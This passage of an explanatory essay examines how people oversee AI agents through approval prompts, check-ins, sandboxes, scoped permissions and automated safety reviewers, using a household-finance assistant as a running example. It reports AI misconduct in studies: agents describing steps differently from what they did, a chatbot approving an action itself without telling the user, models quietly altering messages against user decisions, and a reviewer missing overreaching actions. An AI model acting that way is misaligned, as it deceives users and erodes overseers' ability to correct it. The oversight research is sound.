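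A much stronger alert did change what clinicians prescribed. In *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (2010), Strom, Schinnar and colleagues tested an alert about combining warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which can cause bleeding. The alert was nearly a hard stop, meaning that clinicians had very little scope to continue with the order. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to either this alert or the hospitals' usual practice. Clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes in 57.2% of cases with the alert (111 of 194) and 13.5% without it (20 of 148).

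The researchers ended the trial early, after about six months, because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients, two of whom were waiting for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. Clinicians who knew these patients needed the drug couldn't get it to them quickly enough. The trial measured orders, not bleeding, so it can't show whether the alert prevented more harm than it caused.

Blocking an action until the user completes a demanding step is least risky when waiting is safe. If the assistant blocked a home insurance renewal this way while the owner was on holiday, the house could be left uninsured. Blocking the closure of a savings account would carry less risk, because the account would stay open until she returned. Designers therefore have to consider what happens while the question is unanswered as well as how serious a mistake would be.

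### Deciding before seeing the proposal

All the designs so far show the person a proposed action and try to make them examine it. Another approach is to withhold the proposal until the person has said what they would do. Until then, there is nothing for them to approve unread.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this idea in *To Trust or to Think*. They asked 199 people to reduce the carbohydrates in meals by replacing ingredients, using suggestions from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait for the suggestion, or ask to see it. The researchers called these three designs "cognitive forcing" because they were meant to make people think before relying on the AI.

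Taken together, the forcing designs reduced how often people followed wrong suggestions, but didn't eliminate the problem. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The benefit was larger for people who generally enjoy effortful thinking, so these designs may help least with the people most inclined to rubber-stamp. The experiment lasted one session, so it can't show whether people would still make a real first choice after thirty weeks or would enter anything just to see the answer.

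Making a choice first may also make people attached to it. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional opinion before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and found its advice less useful. Recording the opinion didn't lengthen the task. Sticking to a wrong first opinion is a fault when reading an X-ray, but a check-in about what someone wants may need a view that the assistant hasn't influenced.

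The main difficulty for a household is the amount of work. An owner who has to choose the electricity tariff before she sees the assistant's choice is doing the job she delegated. She couldn't reasonably do this for 20 items every Sunday, but she could answer one open question about her cousin's school fees.

### When neither answer is the safe one

Most of these designs depend on the designer knowing which answer is safer. Chrome's blue button works because leaving a suspicious website is usually the cautious choice. If the assistant proposes to cut the monthly gift from $100 to $60, neither answer is clearly safer, because approving protects the reserve at the cousin's expense. Highlighting either button would substitute the designer's priorities for the owner's, and evidence from consent banners suggests many people would choose the highlighted answer.

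Delays and retyping have the same bias, though less obviously. In Bravo-Lillo and colleagues' security experiments, these steps blocked only the risky answer, and people could always refuse with one click. That is sensible for suspicious software, but on a question about the gift it would make refusing easier than approving and so favour the existing arrangement. The designer could require the same step before either answer. If the owner had to swipe across "School-fee gift: $100 to $60" before either button became active, the swipe would draw her attention to the change without favouring an answer.

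She also needs something to judge the change against. Hossain and colleagues tested a prompt that quotes the user's original instruction word for word, shows the exact action, and, just above the buttons, states its combined effect with the agent's earlier steps. It doesn't label the action as safe or unsafe. The 20 people who used it approved 24.2% of unsafe actions, compared with 32.5% for the group that saw the same facts in a chronological log. That difference could be due to chance, since the plausible range after statistical adjustment ran from 20 percentage points fewer to 4 more. The people who used the prompt took a median of 33 seconds per decision instead of 39, and approved almost as many of the legitimate actions (86% against 88%). The design doesn't depend on one answer being the cautious one, so it could also work for household decisions.

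It helps people judge whether an action fits their instructions, but not whether they still want those instructions. The smaller gift fits the owner's instruction to protect the reserve, so quoting that instruction beside the proposal might reassure her that all is well. To find out whether she still wants the rule, the assistant would do better to ask how much she would like to give her cousin this year before showing her the $60 and the instruction that produced it.

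## Designs that ask less often or ask a better question

Swipes and delays demand more of the owner's attention for each item. An assistant could instead treat her attention as a fixed budget and try to spend it better. Suppose she gives her check-in two minutes every Sunday, whatever it looks like. At 20 seconds an item, she can read six of the 20 items properly, so

overall catch rate = *s* × *c*

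where *s* is the share of wrong items that end up among those she reads, and *c* is the share of these that she recognizes as wrong. If she reads six items at random and recognizes nine mistakes out of ten, she catches 0.3 × 0.9, or 27%. If the assistant puts the doubtful items first, and eight of the year's ten wrong items land among the ones she reads, she catches 72% in the same two minutes.

Removing or reordering items raises *s*, and asking a better question can raise *c*. An assistant can also choose when to ask, or leave most of the checking to another model.

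### Fewer and better-ranked alerts

Hospitals could remove many of their alerts about possible drug interactions. According to *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, intensive care doctors override about 90% of these alerts, and about 84% of those overrides seem appropriate because the alerts are minor. Out of 100 alerts, then, doctors seem to dismiss about 76 rightly and 14 wrongly, and they follow the other 10.

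In a trial, nine Dutch intensive care units switched their software, in randomized order, to show only high-risk drug interactions. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* reports that the use of high-risk drug combinations fell by 12% to 14% among 9,887 patients. Patients also spent less time in intensive care, and staff properly monitored more of the high-risk combinations that remained.

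This is better evidence than an override rate because it concerns the drugs patients received, not whether doctors dismissed an alert. But only five of the nine units had interaction alerts before the trial, so part of the improvement may come from introducing alerts in the other four rather than from removing weak ones.

Ranking alerts by severity keeps the minor ones but makes the serious ones look different. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) examined past hospital records. According to *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review*, the study found that clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts where the software sorted alerts by severity, and 34% where it didn't. The hospitals weren't randomly assigned, so they may have differed in other ways. A rate of exactly 100%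 is also suspicious, because it may mean that clinicians had no way to override those alerts. If so, it shows the effect of a hard stop and is weak evidence about attention.

Both methods depend on knowing which items matter. Pharmacists can list dangerous drug combinations in advance, but no such list exists for a household. An assistant that ranks by dollar amount would put a $900 insurance renewal above a $40 cut in the cousin's gift, even if the owner cares more about the gift. An assistant that has misunderstood the owner's priorities would use those mistaken priorities to rank the items, so the mistakes it is least likely to detect would rank lowest.

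The owner can reduce this risk by setting part of the ranking herself, for example with a rule that anything affecting another person comes first. The assistant could also fill one of her six places with a random item from the bottom of the list. She would lose a little efficiency but have some chance of noticing if the ranking was wrong.

### Limits that make a question unnecessary

A sandbox is a restricted environment in which an agent can work freely because it can't reach anything outside. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes the one in Claude Code. The user decides which folders and internet servers the agent may use, and the operating system enforces those limits on every program the agent starts. Commands within the limits need fewer prompts, and an attempt to go beyond them triggers a request for the user's permission. The sandbox has to restrict both files and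 internet access, because private files could still leak if it restricted only one.

The sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. If a similar limit removed 840 harmless items from the owner's 1,000 a year, the remaining 160 would include all ten wrong ones. She would get about three items a week, which she could read in just over a minute. The share of items that were wrong would rise from 1% to 6.25%. By the earlier break-even calculation, reading them would save her time overall if each mistake took up more than about six minutes of her time, down from 37.

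This assumes that the sandbox removes only harmless prompts and that people then read the rest. Anthropic reports the number of prompts but not the catch rate. A rough test would measure how often sandbox users refuse prompts. If they used to refuse 7% of prompts and the sandbox removed only prompts they would have approved, they should now refuse about 44% of the remaining prompts. A much lower rate would suggest either that the sandbox also removed prompts they would have refused or that they were still approving prompts without reading them.

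The household equivalent might be a separate account holding $300, from which the assistant pays small bills without asking. It couldn't touch the savings, so no single mistake could cost much. This works well for bills but doesn't help with the school-fee gift, because the assistant can shrink the gift without crossing any limit. The harm there is that the owner would have chosen differently.

### Choosing when to ask

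An agent working on a long job can ask for confirmation after every step, only at the end, or somewhere in between. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) worked out how to place the checks so that the whole job takes the least time.

In an initial study, eight people supervised commercial agents on five tasks, such as booking a trip and filling an online shopping cart. When the result looked wrong, they usually went back to the start, looked through the steps until they found the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid everything from there. Seven of the eight disliked being consulted only at the end. But one said that if the alternative were checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself".

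The model puts a time on each part of this routine. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*. The expected time to finish the job is

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *C* + *P* × *V*(*j*) + Σ *Q*(*m*) × [*D*(*m*) + *K* + *R*(*m*) + *V*(*m* − 1)]

The sum runs over every step *m* where the first error could be, from *i* + 1 to *j*. The symbols mean:

- *C*: the time the check takes
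- *P*: the chance that all the steps since the last check are right
- *Q*(*m*): the chance that the first error is at step *m*
- *D*(*m*): the time to look through the steps until the user finds the error
- *K*: the time to explain the correction
- *R*(*m*): the time the agent needs to redo steps *m* to *j*
- *V*: the shortest expected time from a given step to the end of the job

A program starts from the final step, which always gets a check, and works backwards to find the best place for the next check after each earlier step.

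Suppose that in a six-step job, a check takes 10 seconds, looking at a single step takes 5 seconds, and the agent needs 20 seconds to redo a step. For simplicity, suppose also that redone steps always succeed and that explaining corrections takes no time. The table shows the expected seconds spent on checking, finding errors and redoing work.

| When the agent asks | Each step is right 90% of the time | Each step is right 99% of the time |
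|---|---|---|
| After every step | 75 | 62 |
| After steps 2, 4 and 6 | 52 | 32 |
| After steps 3 and 6 | 48 | 23 |
| Only at the end | 53 | 15 |

With the less reliable agent, one extra check halfway saves about five seconds. With the more reliable one, it wastes eight.

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task once with the schedule's intermediate checks and once with a single check at the end. The average time fell from 264.7 seconds with the single check to 228.9 with the intermediate checks (13.54%), and 39 of the 48 people preferred the intermediate checks.

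Nearly all the saving came from early errors. The extra checks cut the total time by about 29% when the agent went wrong near the start and by about 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but added 4.5% when the error came late. Each check was also 38% quicker on average, because people only had to consider the latest steps.

The results depend heavily on how often the agent makes mistakes. Zhou and colleagues assumed it got each step right between 87.5% and 93% of the time, so it would finish only about a third of its jobs without an error. They matched this to benchmark results for models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. Agents have become far more reliable since then, and as the table shows, the same formula would now result in fewer checks.

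The model also assumes that a check always reveals whether the work is right. That was reasonable in the experiment, where six of each person's seven trials contained an error and participants had good reason to check carefully. But a user who rubber-stamps the halfway check spends time on it without finding anything. She may also make the error harder to find later, because the model treats every step before a confirmed check as correct and excludes those steps from the search.

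Even attentive people can't always say whether a step is wrong. In two of the hotel bookings in the preliminary study, participants missed what the researchers counted as an error. In one of them, the agent had chosen a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links, which some travellers would prefer. Zhou and colleagues therefore limit their model to tasks with a clear difference between right and wrong results, which excludes the decision about the cousin's gift.

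Part of the idea still applies to the household. Most items on the Sunday list don't depend on one another, but a misunderstood instruction causes the same mistake every month. An assistant could ask soon after the owner gives it a new instruction, when a misunderstanding is most likely and has done the least damage. One participant wanted the same from a new employee, who should show the intermediate steps until they have earned some trust and then show just the result.

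The problem is that the schedule is designed only to save time. By this reasoning, an assistant that had carried out the gift instruction correctly for two years would hardly need to ask about it, even though the owner's wishes could have changed since then. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future models include money, emotional burden and risk, and that some high-stakes checks be mandatory however accurate the agent is.

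### Approving a plan instead of its steps

Claude Code can present a plan before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of prompts for single actions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinize plans more than single actions. They may well do so, because they see the plan before work begins and it concerns what they want done.

But a plan also contains more to object to. Suppose that each step of a plan has the same 3% chance of displeasing the user as a single action does. With 16 steps, the chance that at least one of them displeases her is

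1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 39%

So a user who paid no more attention to a plan than to each single prompt could produce the same difference. Plans also leave more room for taste, because a program can be reorganized in many reasonable ways, while few users would object to running its tests. Rejecting a plan takes little effort and may only be a way to ask for a revision.

None of these explanations makes plan approval a bad idea. A person who refuses a plan because she prefers another approach is using the check-in as intended. But the 39% doesn't measure how many bad plans people catch or how many they approve.

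For the household, the assistant could send a one-page plan every three months in place of some weekly lists. The plan might be to keep the reserve at three months' pay, look for cheaper insurance in March, and cut the school-fee gift first if money runs short. The owner would see the rule about the gift next to the alternatives before it took effect, whereas the weekly list would show her only a $60 payment.

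An agent may not follow the plan its owner approved. The most common error that Zhou and colleagues saw in their preliminary study was a mismatch between an agent's description of a step and what it did. In one case the agent reported choosing July 4th as a start date, but the screen showed July 9th. The owner would still need a record of what happened that doesn't rely on the agent's own account.

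### Showing what an action adds up to

Sometimes a request looks harmless because the problem lies in earlier steps. In a November 2026 study that tested prompts showing consequences, Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile some invoices and send the auditor only the totals. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a report, then asks permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is ordinary, so the prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

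The household version could be a school-fee gift that shrinks by $10 in each of four months. Each item reads "School-fee gift reduced by $10", and the owner doesn't object. She would see what she was agreeing to if the prompt read "This would bring the gift to $60, from $100 in May".

The prompt described in the previous section is meant for such cases, and it draws on a record that doesn't rely on the agent's own account. People who saw this prompt approved 24.2% of unsafe actions, compared with 55% for a conventional prompt. Most of that improvement came from having the facts, since a chronological log did nearly as well. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, the summary did no better than the log, and people in each group approved 7 of 30.

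Half of the requests in the study were malicious, far more than anyone would encounter at home. This matters because the better prompt took more work. The median decision took about 17 seconds longer than with the conventional prompt, and people rated their workload at 43 instead of 27 on a 100-point scale.

Those 17 extra seconds per item would add up to about 90 minutes for each additional mistake caught on the household's full list, where 1% of items are wrong. They would add up to about 15 minutes on a list that a sandbox or a good ranking had cut to 160 items, with 6.25% of them wrong. A fuller question is therefore more worthwhile once the assistant has stopped asking the easy ones.

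A summary can also mislead. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong statement of the consequences could make people less careful, and they propose testing whether reviewers would notice. Their design shows where evidence is missing and links each statement to the events behind it, though the links help only people who follow them.

### Permissions with a stated scope

"Always allow" removes prompts, but Li and colleagues showed that it also lets through actions the user never had in mind. They built a system that offers narrower choices. For example, when an agent asks to search a folder for prices, the user can allow searches in that folder or in the larger one that contains it. Later searches within those limits go ahead without a prompt. The system prompts the user again if the agent tries to look elsewhere, delete something or send the results to a new place.

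Li and colleagues had 16 people complete three tasks with these choices and three with ordinary prompts. People granted a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions when they could limit it, compared with 13.3% when they couldn't. The system allowed 41.9% of the agent's actions without a new prompt because an earlier permission covered them. Fifteen of the 16 people preferred this system to ordinary prompts, and the other had no preference.

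The increase in lasting permissions is less worrying than it would normally be because each one had a limit, so a careless choice could do less damage. People may also have been more willing to decide once because the choice they were offered was closer to what they meant. The study had only 16 participants and used short tasks, so it can't show whether people would gradually choose wider limits to avoid prompts, as many developers have done with their own rules.

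Li and colleagues also replayed the 50 real sessions in which they had found 291 actions beyond the user's earlier approvals. Their system stopped 278 of those actions (95.5%). This measure favors the system because they used its own definition of a boundary to decide which actions had crossed one, and users might have drawn the boundaries elsewhere.

Participants could also write prohibitions in ordinary language, and the system correctly enforced 45 of 48. It failed on vague ones such as "don't touch my photos" and couldn't handle time limits such as "allow for today". The lack of time limits is a serious gap for the household, where the owner might want to say "pay the plumber up to $200 this month" or "trim the gift if you must, but ask me again in September".

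Existing products rarely offer this middle ground. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents. The commercial agents tended either to ask constantly or to let a model decide, with little transparency or control for the user. Under its "Needs approval" setting, Anthropic's Claude chatbot sometimes approved an action itself, such as creating a draft email, without telling the user. Only six of the 21 proposals clearly let people change or withdraw a permission later, although most of the commercial agents did.

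### Leaving the routine checks to a model

An automated reviewer reduces the number of approval requests the most. When Claude Code's reviewer blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval.

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that the reviewer had wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by its staff's agents. It had missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. With so few cases, the true share could be from about 9% to 30%. The 52 included only actions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards, so they leave out any that nobody noticed.

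In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Judging what a person has consented to is also the hardest part of managing their household.

Anthropic acknowledged that a person who carefully approves every action might be worse off with the reviewer, since "you're trading your own judgment" for a model that makes mistakes. But few people seem to be that careful. The reviewer did better than people in Anthropic's later experiment with testers and in its comparison of flagged real sessions, where serious unrequested harm appeared in 2.4% of sessions with the reviewer and 6.3% with human approval.

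A reviewer can also make the remaining prompts much more worth reading. Suppose that one action in 200 is dangerous. Out of 10,000 actions, a reviewer with the March error rates would block about 42 of the 50 dangerous ones and about 40 of the 9,950 harmless ones. A person who decided only on blocked actions would see about 82 prompts instead of 10,000, and she would have good reason to read each one because about half would be dangerous. But she would never see the eight or so dangerous actions that the reviewer let through.

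Hossain and colleagues suggest passing a case to a person only when a reviewer lacks the evidence to decide. They tested the monitor behind their prompts on 120 unsafe actions and 120 safe ones. It answered "unknown" for eight, six of them unsafe, so reviewing those eight would have been a good use of a person's attention. The monitor also missed seven unsafe actions without expressing any doubt, and a person who was shown only the uncertain cases couldn't have caught them. The researchers didn't test how people would answer the uncertain cases.

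### What a safety reviewer leaves out

All this protects the user from harm, but it doesn't keep her involved. When Li and colleagues replayed their 50 sessions through Anthropic's reviewer, it stopped only six of the 291 actions that went beyond the user's earlier approvals. They don't consider this a fault, because the reviewer is meant to judge whether an action is dangerous in itself, not whether a particular user had agreed to it. All 16 participants said they would trust the scoped system over the reviewer if the reviewer approved an action and the scoped system asked about it, and one said it was "better to be bothered than have catastrophic consequences".

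Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that no model can fully replace the person, because some of the information needed for a decision exists only in her head. A better model can draw better conclusions from what she has said, but it has no access to preferences she hasn't expressed or hasn't yet formed.

Wang and colleagues also point to industry practice. Of 21 agent products they examined in April 2026, 15 asked for approval while the agent worked, 16 let users limit what it could reach, and 14 let users write rules. None relied solely on a model's reading of the user's intentions. That evidence weakened four months later, when Anthropic made its automated reviewer the default on most plans. It was never strong evidence that people's approvals worked, as they themselves describe users turning into "OK-button machines".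 Their argument about missing information doesn't depend on what companies sell.

An automated reviewer would probably stop an assistant from emptying its owner's savings account. It would have no reason to stop the cut in her cousin's gift, which is small, reversible and in line with her instructions. If the reviewer referred only dangerous or uncertain actions to her, she might not hear from it for a year. She could use the time saved to answer one question about the gift, but the assistant would have to raise it unprompted, since nothing in the week's transactions would look like a problem.

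## Whether check-ins about a person's own decisions would decay in the same way

Most of the evidence so far concerns prompts that arrive many times a day, interrupt another task, and often have an answer that an expert could supply. The owner's Sunday list arrives once a week, at a quiet time, and includes some decisions only she can make. None of the studies described so far followed people through months of such check-ins, so any forecast relies on comparison with other prompts.

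### Reasons to expect less decay

Check-ins can be much rarer than warnings. The students who installed risky apps saw an average of 71 warnings in three weeks. At four check-ins a year, the owner would take almost 18 years to see that many. She could also answer them when no other task is waiting. But a decision that no longer suits her could stay in effect for three months before the next check-in.

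She also has a stake in the answers. In the dialog experiment by Busse and colleagues, people made fewer wrong choices when their own money was at risk. The owner cares how much her cousin gets, but probably not which day the water bill goes out, so this advantage holds only if the assistant doesn't ask her about details like the bill's date. Petridis and colleagues suggest that the person and the assistant agree beforehand on which milestones and ambiguities need a check-in. For the household, these might be the start of a school year and any instruction that could mean two things.

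A language model can also word each check-in differently. This may help a little, as polymorphic warnings did, but new text in a familiar layout didn't keep students reading the app permissions. Varying the wording also makes it harder for the owner to compare one check-in with the last, and it gives the assistant more freedom in how it presents its own decisions.

### Reasons to expect as much decay or more

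A good assistant is seldom wrong, so reading its check-ins is less worthwhile. But a personal decision can also become wrong because the person has changed, even if the assistant has made no mistake. A woman whose assistant has paid her bills correctly for two years can't infer from that record whether she still wants a rule that reduces her cousin's gift.

A careless yes to a check-in, like one to a consent banner, may never cause visible harm. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that review can become reflexive long before any failure gets through.

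People also bring habits from earlier prompts to new ones. *Impact of Warning Pop-Up Messages on the Gambling Behavior, Craving, and Cognitions*, a randomized trial with online gamblers, reports that 53.6% of participants said the messages disturbed them. Many found the messages more irritating because they associated them with pop-up advertisements. An owner who has spent years closing advertisements, cookie banners and screen-time reminders may treat her first check-in the same way.

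The most serious difficulty is that the person judges the assistant by a summary the assistant wrote. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) tested what happens when an assistant writes a document that departs from the user's decision without telling the user. 360 American adults managed an imaginary $10,000 investment in a startup. Each first worked with an assistant on a letter promoting the startup, then chose to withdraw and asked for a letter cancelling the investment. The assistant's replies were scripted.

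For 60 of these people, the assistant wrote a letter that suspended the investment instead of cancelling it, and didn't mention the change. Forty-five sent it, seven sent a letter that cancelled the investment, and eight sent nothing. When the assistant wrote the letter as asked, 53 of 60 people sent the cancellation. People who got the altered letter were no more likely than the others to feel that the assistant had questioned their decision.

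Not all of the 45 people who sent the suspension letter had missed the change. Afterwards, 34 of them said they wanted a suspension, and the letter may have persuaded them. Some would have changed their minds anyway, since 26 of the 60 people whose assistant did as asked also ended up preferring a suspension. The clearest failures are the other 11, who still said they wanted to cancel. They were 18% of all those whose assistant made the change. They had made the decision minutes earlier and had only one letter to check.

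Real models make such changes too. Yang had six models write messages about rehiring an employee, or ruling out a return, after long conversations in which the user had come to lean the other way. Of the 197 messages the models delivered, 71 contained unrequested changes, mostly a softer or more apologetic tone. An assistant that remembers that its owner is anxious about her savings might similarly describe the smaller gift as "keeping your reserve on track", which would be true but would make her less likely to object.

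### Pop-up messages for gamblers

Online gambling sites have long shown repeated messages meant to make people reflect on what they are doing. These messages resemble check-ins more than security warnings do, because gamblers spend their own money and are often the best judges of whether they want to continue.

Auer and Griffiths (2015), in *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up*, studied a message that appeared after 1,000 consecutive slot games, or about an hour of play. The original version stated the number of games and asked whether the player wanted to go on. A new version added that few people play that long, that the chance of winning doesn't rise with time, and that a break often helps. The researchers drew 800,000 sessions from the three months before the change and 800,000 from the three months after.

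Players stopped at once in 75 of the 11,232 sessions that reached the original message (0.67%), and in 169 of the 11,878 that reached the new one (about 1.4%). Better content may have doubled the rate, but novelty could explain some of the gain, because the original message had been in use since 2011 and the researchers measured the new one in its first three months. Of the 71 players who stopped after the original message, 59 also played on past it at least once. On those occasions they may have ignored it, or read it and wanted to keep playing.

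Two randomized experiments are a better test. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Do Behaviorally Informed Pop-Up Messages Curb Problematic Gambling Behavior?* (2023) reports results for 14,153 customers of two gambling companies. One message appeared at login every two weeks and stated how much the player had bet and won or lost. The player had to dismiss it before betting. This message is the closest match in this research to the owner's Sunday list. The table compares each group with players who saw no messages.

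| Message | Players in the group | Period measured | Change in amount bet | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casino: summary after each hour of play | 2,803 | 8 weeks | +4.5% | No |
| Casino: advice on healthy habits | 2,722 | 8 weeks | +0.3% | No |
| Casino: one warning about rising activity | 2,857 | 8 weeks | +8.9% | Yes |
| Sports betting: summary after each hour of play | 776 | 5 weeks | +2.1% | No |
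| Sports betting: advice on healthy habits | 770 | 5 weeks | +5.5% | No |
| Sports betting: fortnightly statement | 766 | 5 weeks | +4.6% | No |

In its summary, the authority says no message had a significant effect, but its own figures show that the group assigned to the warning bet significantly more (p = 0.02). The warning probably didn't cause this. Only players in the top 30% for time spent playing could receive it, so they would have had to bet about a third more to raise the whole group's average by that much. But the biggest spenders in that group bet slightly less than their counterparts who saw no messages. With six comparisons, one result like this could easily arise by chance.

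The fortnightly statement didn't detectably reduce betting, but the estimate is imprecise and, judging by its p-value, the true effect could be anything from a 7% fall to a 16% rise. Repetition can't explain the lack of a detectable reduction, because players would have seen the statement only two or three times in five weeks. Either they never took it in or nothing in it changed their minds, and the experiment didn't test which.

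The hourly summaries come closer to a test of a familiar reminder, because both companies already used them before the experiment. Removing them for some players made no detectable difference to how much those players bet. Evidently, an established reminder can stay in place for years without anyone noticing that it has little effect, although it may never have had more.

Other studies look more encouraging. *The Effects of Responsible Gambling Pop-Up Messages on Gambling Behaviors and Cognitions* (Bjørseth, Simensen and colleagues, 2021) combined 18 studies and found that pop-up messages changed gambling behaviour by about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. But the effect was short-term and varied significantly between studies, and neither the setting nor the kind of participant explained why. The review also excluded messages spread over weeks or months, which are the most like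 check-ins.

Timing may matter more than wording. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* calls the evidence on general pop-ups mixed, but describes a study in which people who saw warnings while they were winning played the fewest games. Warnings during a losing run didn't slow people down. A Norwegian experiment in 2020, reported in *The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior*, forced people to stop for 90 seconds, five minutes or 15 minutes after an hour's play. According to *Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling*, people whose breaks lasted 15 minutes then stayed away for disproportionately longer. They may have found something else to do during the break, but an interruption that people can dismiss in a second doesn't give them time for that.

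These results apply only partly to check-ins. Gambling sites compete for the player's attention, and the messages urge people to stop something they are enjoying. In a check-in, the assistant asks the owner what she wants, and a good check-in makes that easy to get. But the gambling evidence does show that people may not change what they do when given accurate information about their own money, even in a message they must dismiss.

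### Reminders that a chatbot isn't human

Two American states now require repeated reminders in companion chatbots, which are designed to keep people company. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires a notice that the user isn't communicating with a human. The notice must appear when a conversation begins, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the conversation continues. Alex Bores, a state lawmaker, said in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors* (2025) that such an interruption can curb the process by which some people develop feelings for a machine.

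The California Legislature's *CA SB243* is closer to an opt-out check-in. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind them, at least every three hours in a continuing conversation, to take a break and that it isn't human. The California Senate Judiciary Committee explains that for other users, the operator must disclose that the chatbot isn't human only if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* notes that individuals can sue under the California law, while only the attorney general can seek penalties under New York's.

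If habituation works here as it did with app permissions, people may soon stop paying attention to the New York notice. Someone who talks to an AI companion every day will see it at least 365 times a year, reaching 71 times in about ten weeks. The notice also has the same content each time and requires no decision.

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo object that reminders that a chatbot isn't human could fail even if people read every one. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarizes their February 2026 opinion paper. They cite studies in which people became strongly attached to a companion they knew was a machine. Some people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip, and confiding deepens attachment. Reminding isolated people that their one source of support isn't a person could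 add to their distress, and the researchers fear that in extreme cases it could encourage suicidal thoughts.

This argument draws on related research rather than a trial of the reminders, and its authors want studies of when to send reminders and when to hold them back. It still applies to the household, where "Remember that your assistant is managing your money" would tell the owner only what she already knows. A check-in can also hurt. If her cousin had just died, a cheerful question about next month's school fees would be cruel, and an assistant on a fixed schedule might well send it.

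### Who has to notice that something needs attention

Critics of approval prompts agree that people rubber-stamp them but disagree about what should replace them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who rely on an agent get less practice at the work, so they become worse at judging it and their approvals become less reliable. If developers then train the agent on those approvals, it may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. In the household, an assistant rewarded for each "yes" could get better at writing lists the owner approves without getting better at following her wishes.

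The feedback loop in this position paper is a hypothesis. The paper's slogan also conflates relying on an agent with overseeing it. The owner would forget how her household runs because the assistant runs it, with or without check-ins, and she would probably forget sooner without them. So the argument is a reason to improve check-ins, as Mitchell and colleagues want.

The paper proposes that people record their own view before seeing the agent's, review related actions in batches, and answer questions such as "what evidence would change your mind?" It also suggests planting known errors and having people regularly do the work unaided. An owner could do the unaided work by planning a month's budget herself once a year. Other remedies, such as rotating staff or separating reviewers from those who benefit from approval, need an organization. The paper acknowledges that monitoring how carefully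 people review is a form of surveillance, and that people may dislike systems that stop them relying too much on AI.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that approving an agent's actions while it works is far more demanding than judging a page of search results. That is a good answer for someone supervising a coding agent, but it has less force for a review at the kitchen table, where the owner can take as long as she likes.

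In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose that the agent decide when to ask. They warn that people may approve requests for verification by rule of thumb if the requests come too often. They would have the system let routine work with little at stake or little uncertainty go ahead smoothly, and demand a justification or manual intervention when it is unsure or meets something unexpected. Where uncertainty is high, they favour bringing people in as problems arise rather than at checkpoints set in advance.

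This would spare the owner most of her list but, like an automated reviewer, it could also let the smaller gift through. Part of the remedy is in Tomašev and colleagues' own work. They also classify tasks by how far success is a matter of preference, and say that highly subjective tasks typically need a person to specify the values. An assistant that applied this test would ask about the gift even when it was confident.

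Others hold that being able to intervene matters more than approving each step. Experienced users of Claude Code, who approve fewer steps and interrupt more, seem to work this way. This approach suits decisions whose failures are visible and reversible. If the assistant forgets the electricity bill, the supplier will send the owner a reminder and she can pay it, but she can't step in over a gift she has forgotten about.

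These positions differ mainly on who has to notice that a decision needs the owner's attention. Neither the owner nor the assistant is well placed to notice when her wishes no longer match an old instruction, because she isn't thinking about the instruction and the assistant can't see the change from the account. The best argument for keeping some scheduled check-ins is that they happen even if neither of them notices.

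### A weekly question or a quarterly review

Suppose the owner can choose between two check-ins. In one, the assistant asks every Sunday, "Is everything still fine?" In the other, it asks every three months what she wants done with her money, and only then shows her what it has been doing. The table is based on five seconds for each weekly question and 15 minutes for each quarterly review.

| | Weekly "Is everything still fine?" | Quarterly review, priorities first |
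|---|---|---|
| Check-ins in a year | 52 | 4 |
| Time in a year | About 4 minutes | 1 hour |
| Easiest answer | "Yes" | Whatever she wrote last time |
| How a conflict comes to light | She remembers it unprompted | The assistant compares her answer with its records |

The weekly question is quick because it relies on her memory. She could answer "no" only if she already knew that the gift had shrunk. In the review, she writes down what she wants, so she can't just answer "yes". If she writes that her cousin should get $100 a month, the assistant has to show her that it has been sending $60, and she doesn't need to notice the difference herself.

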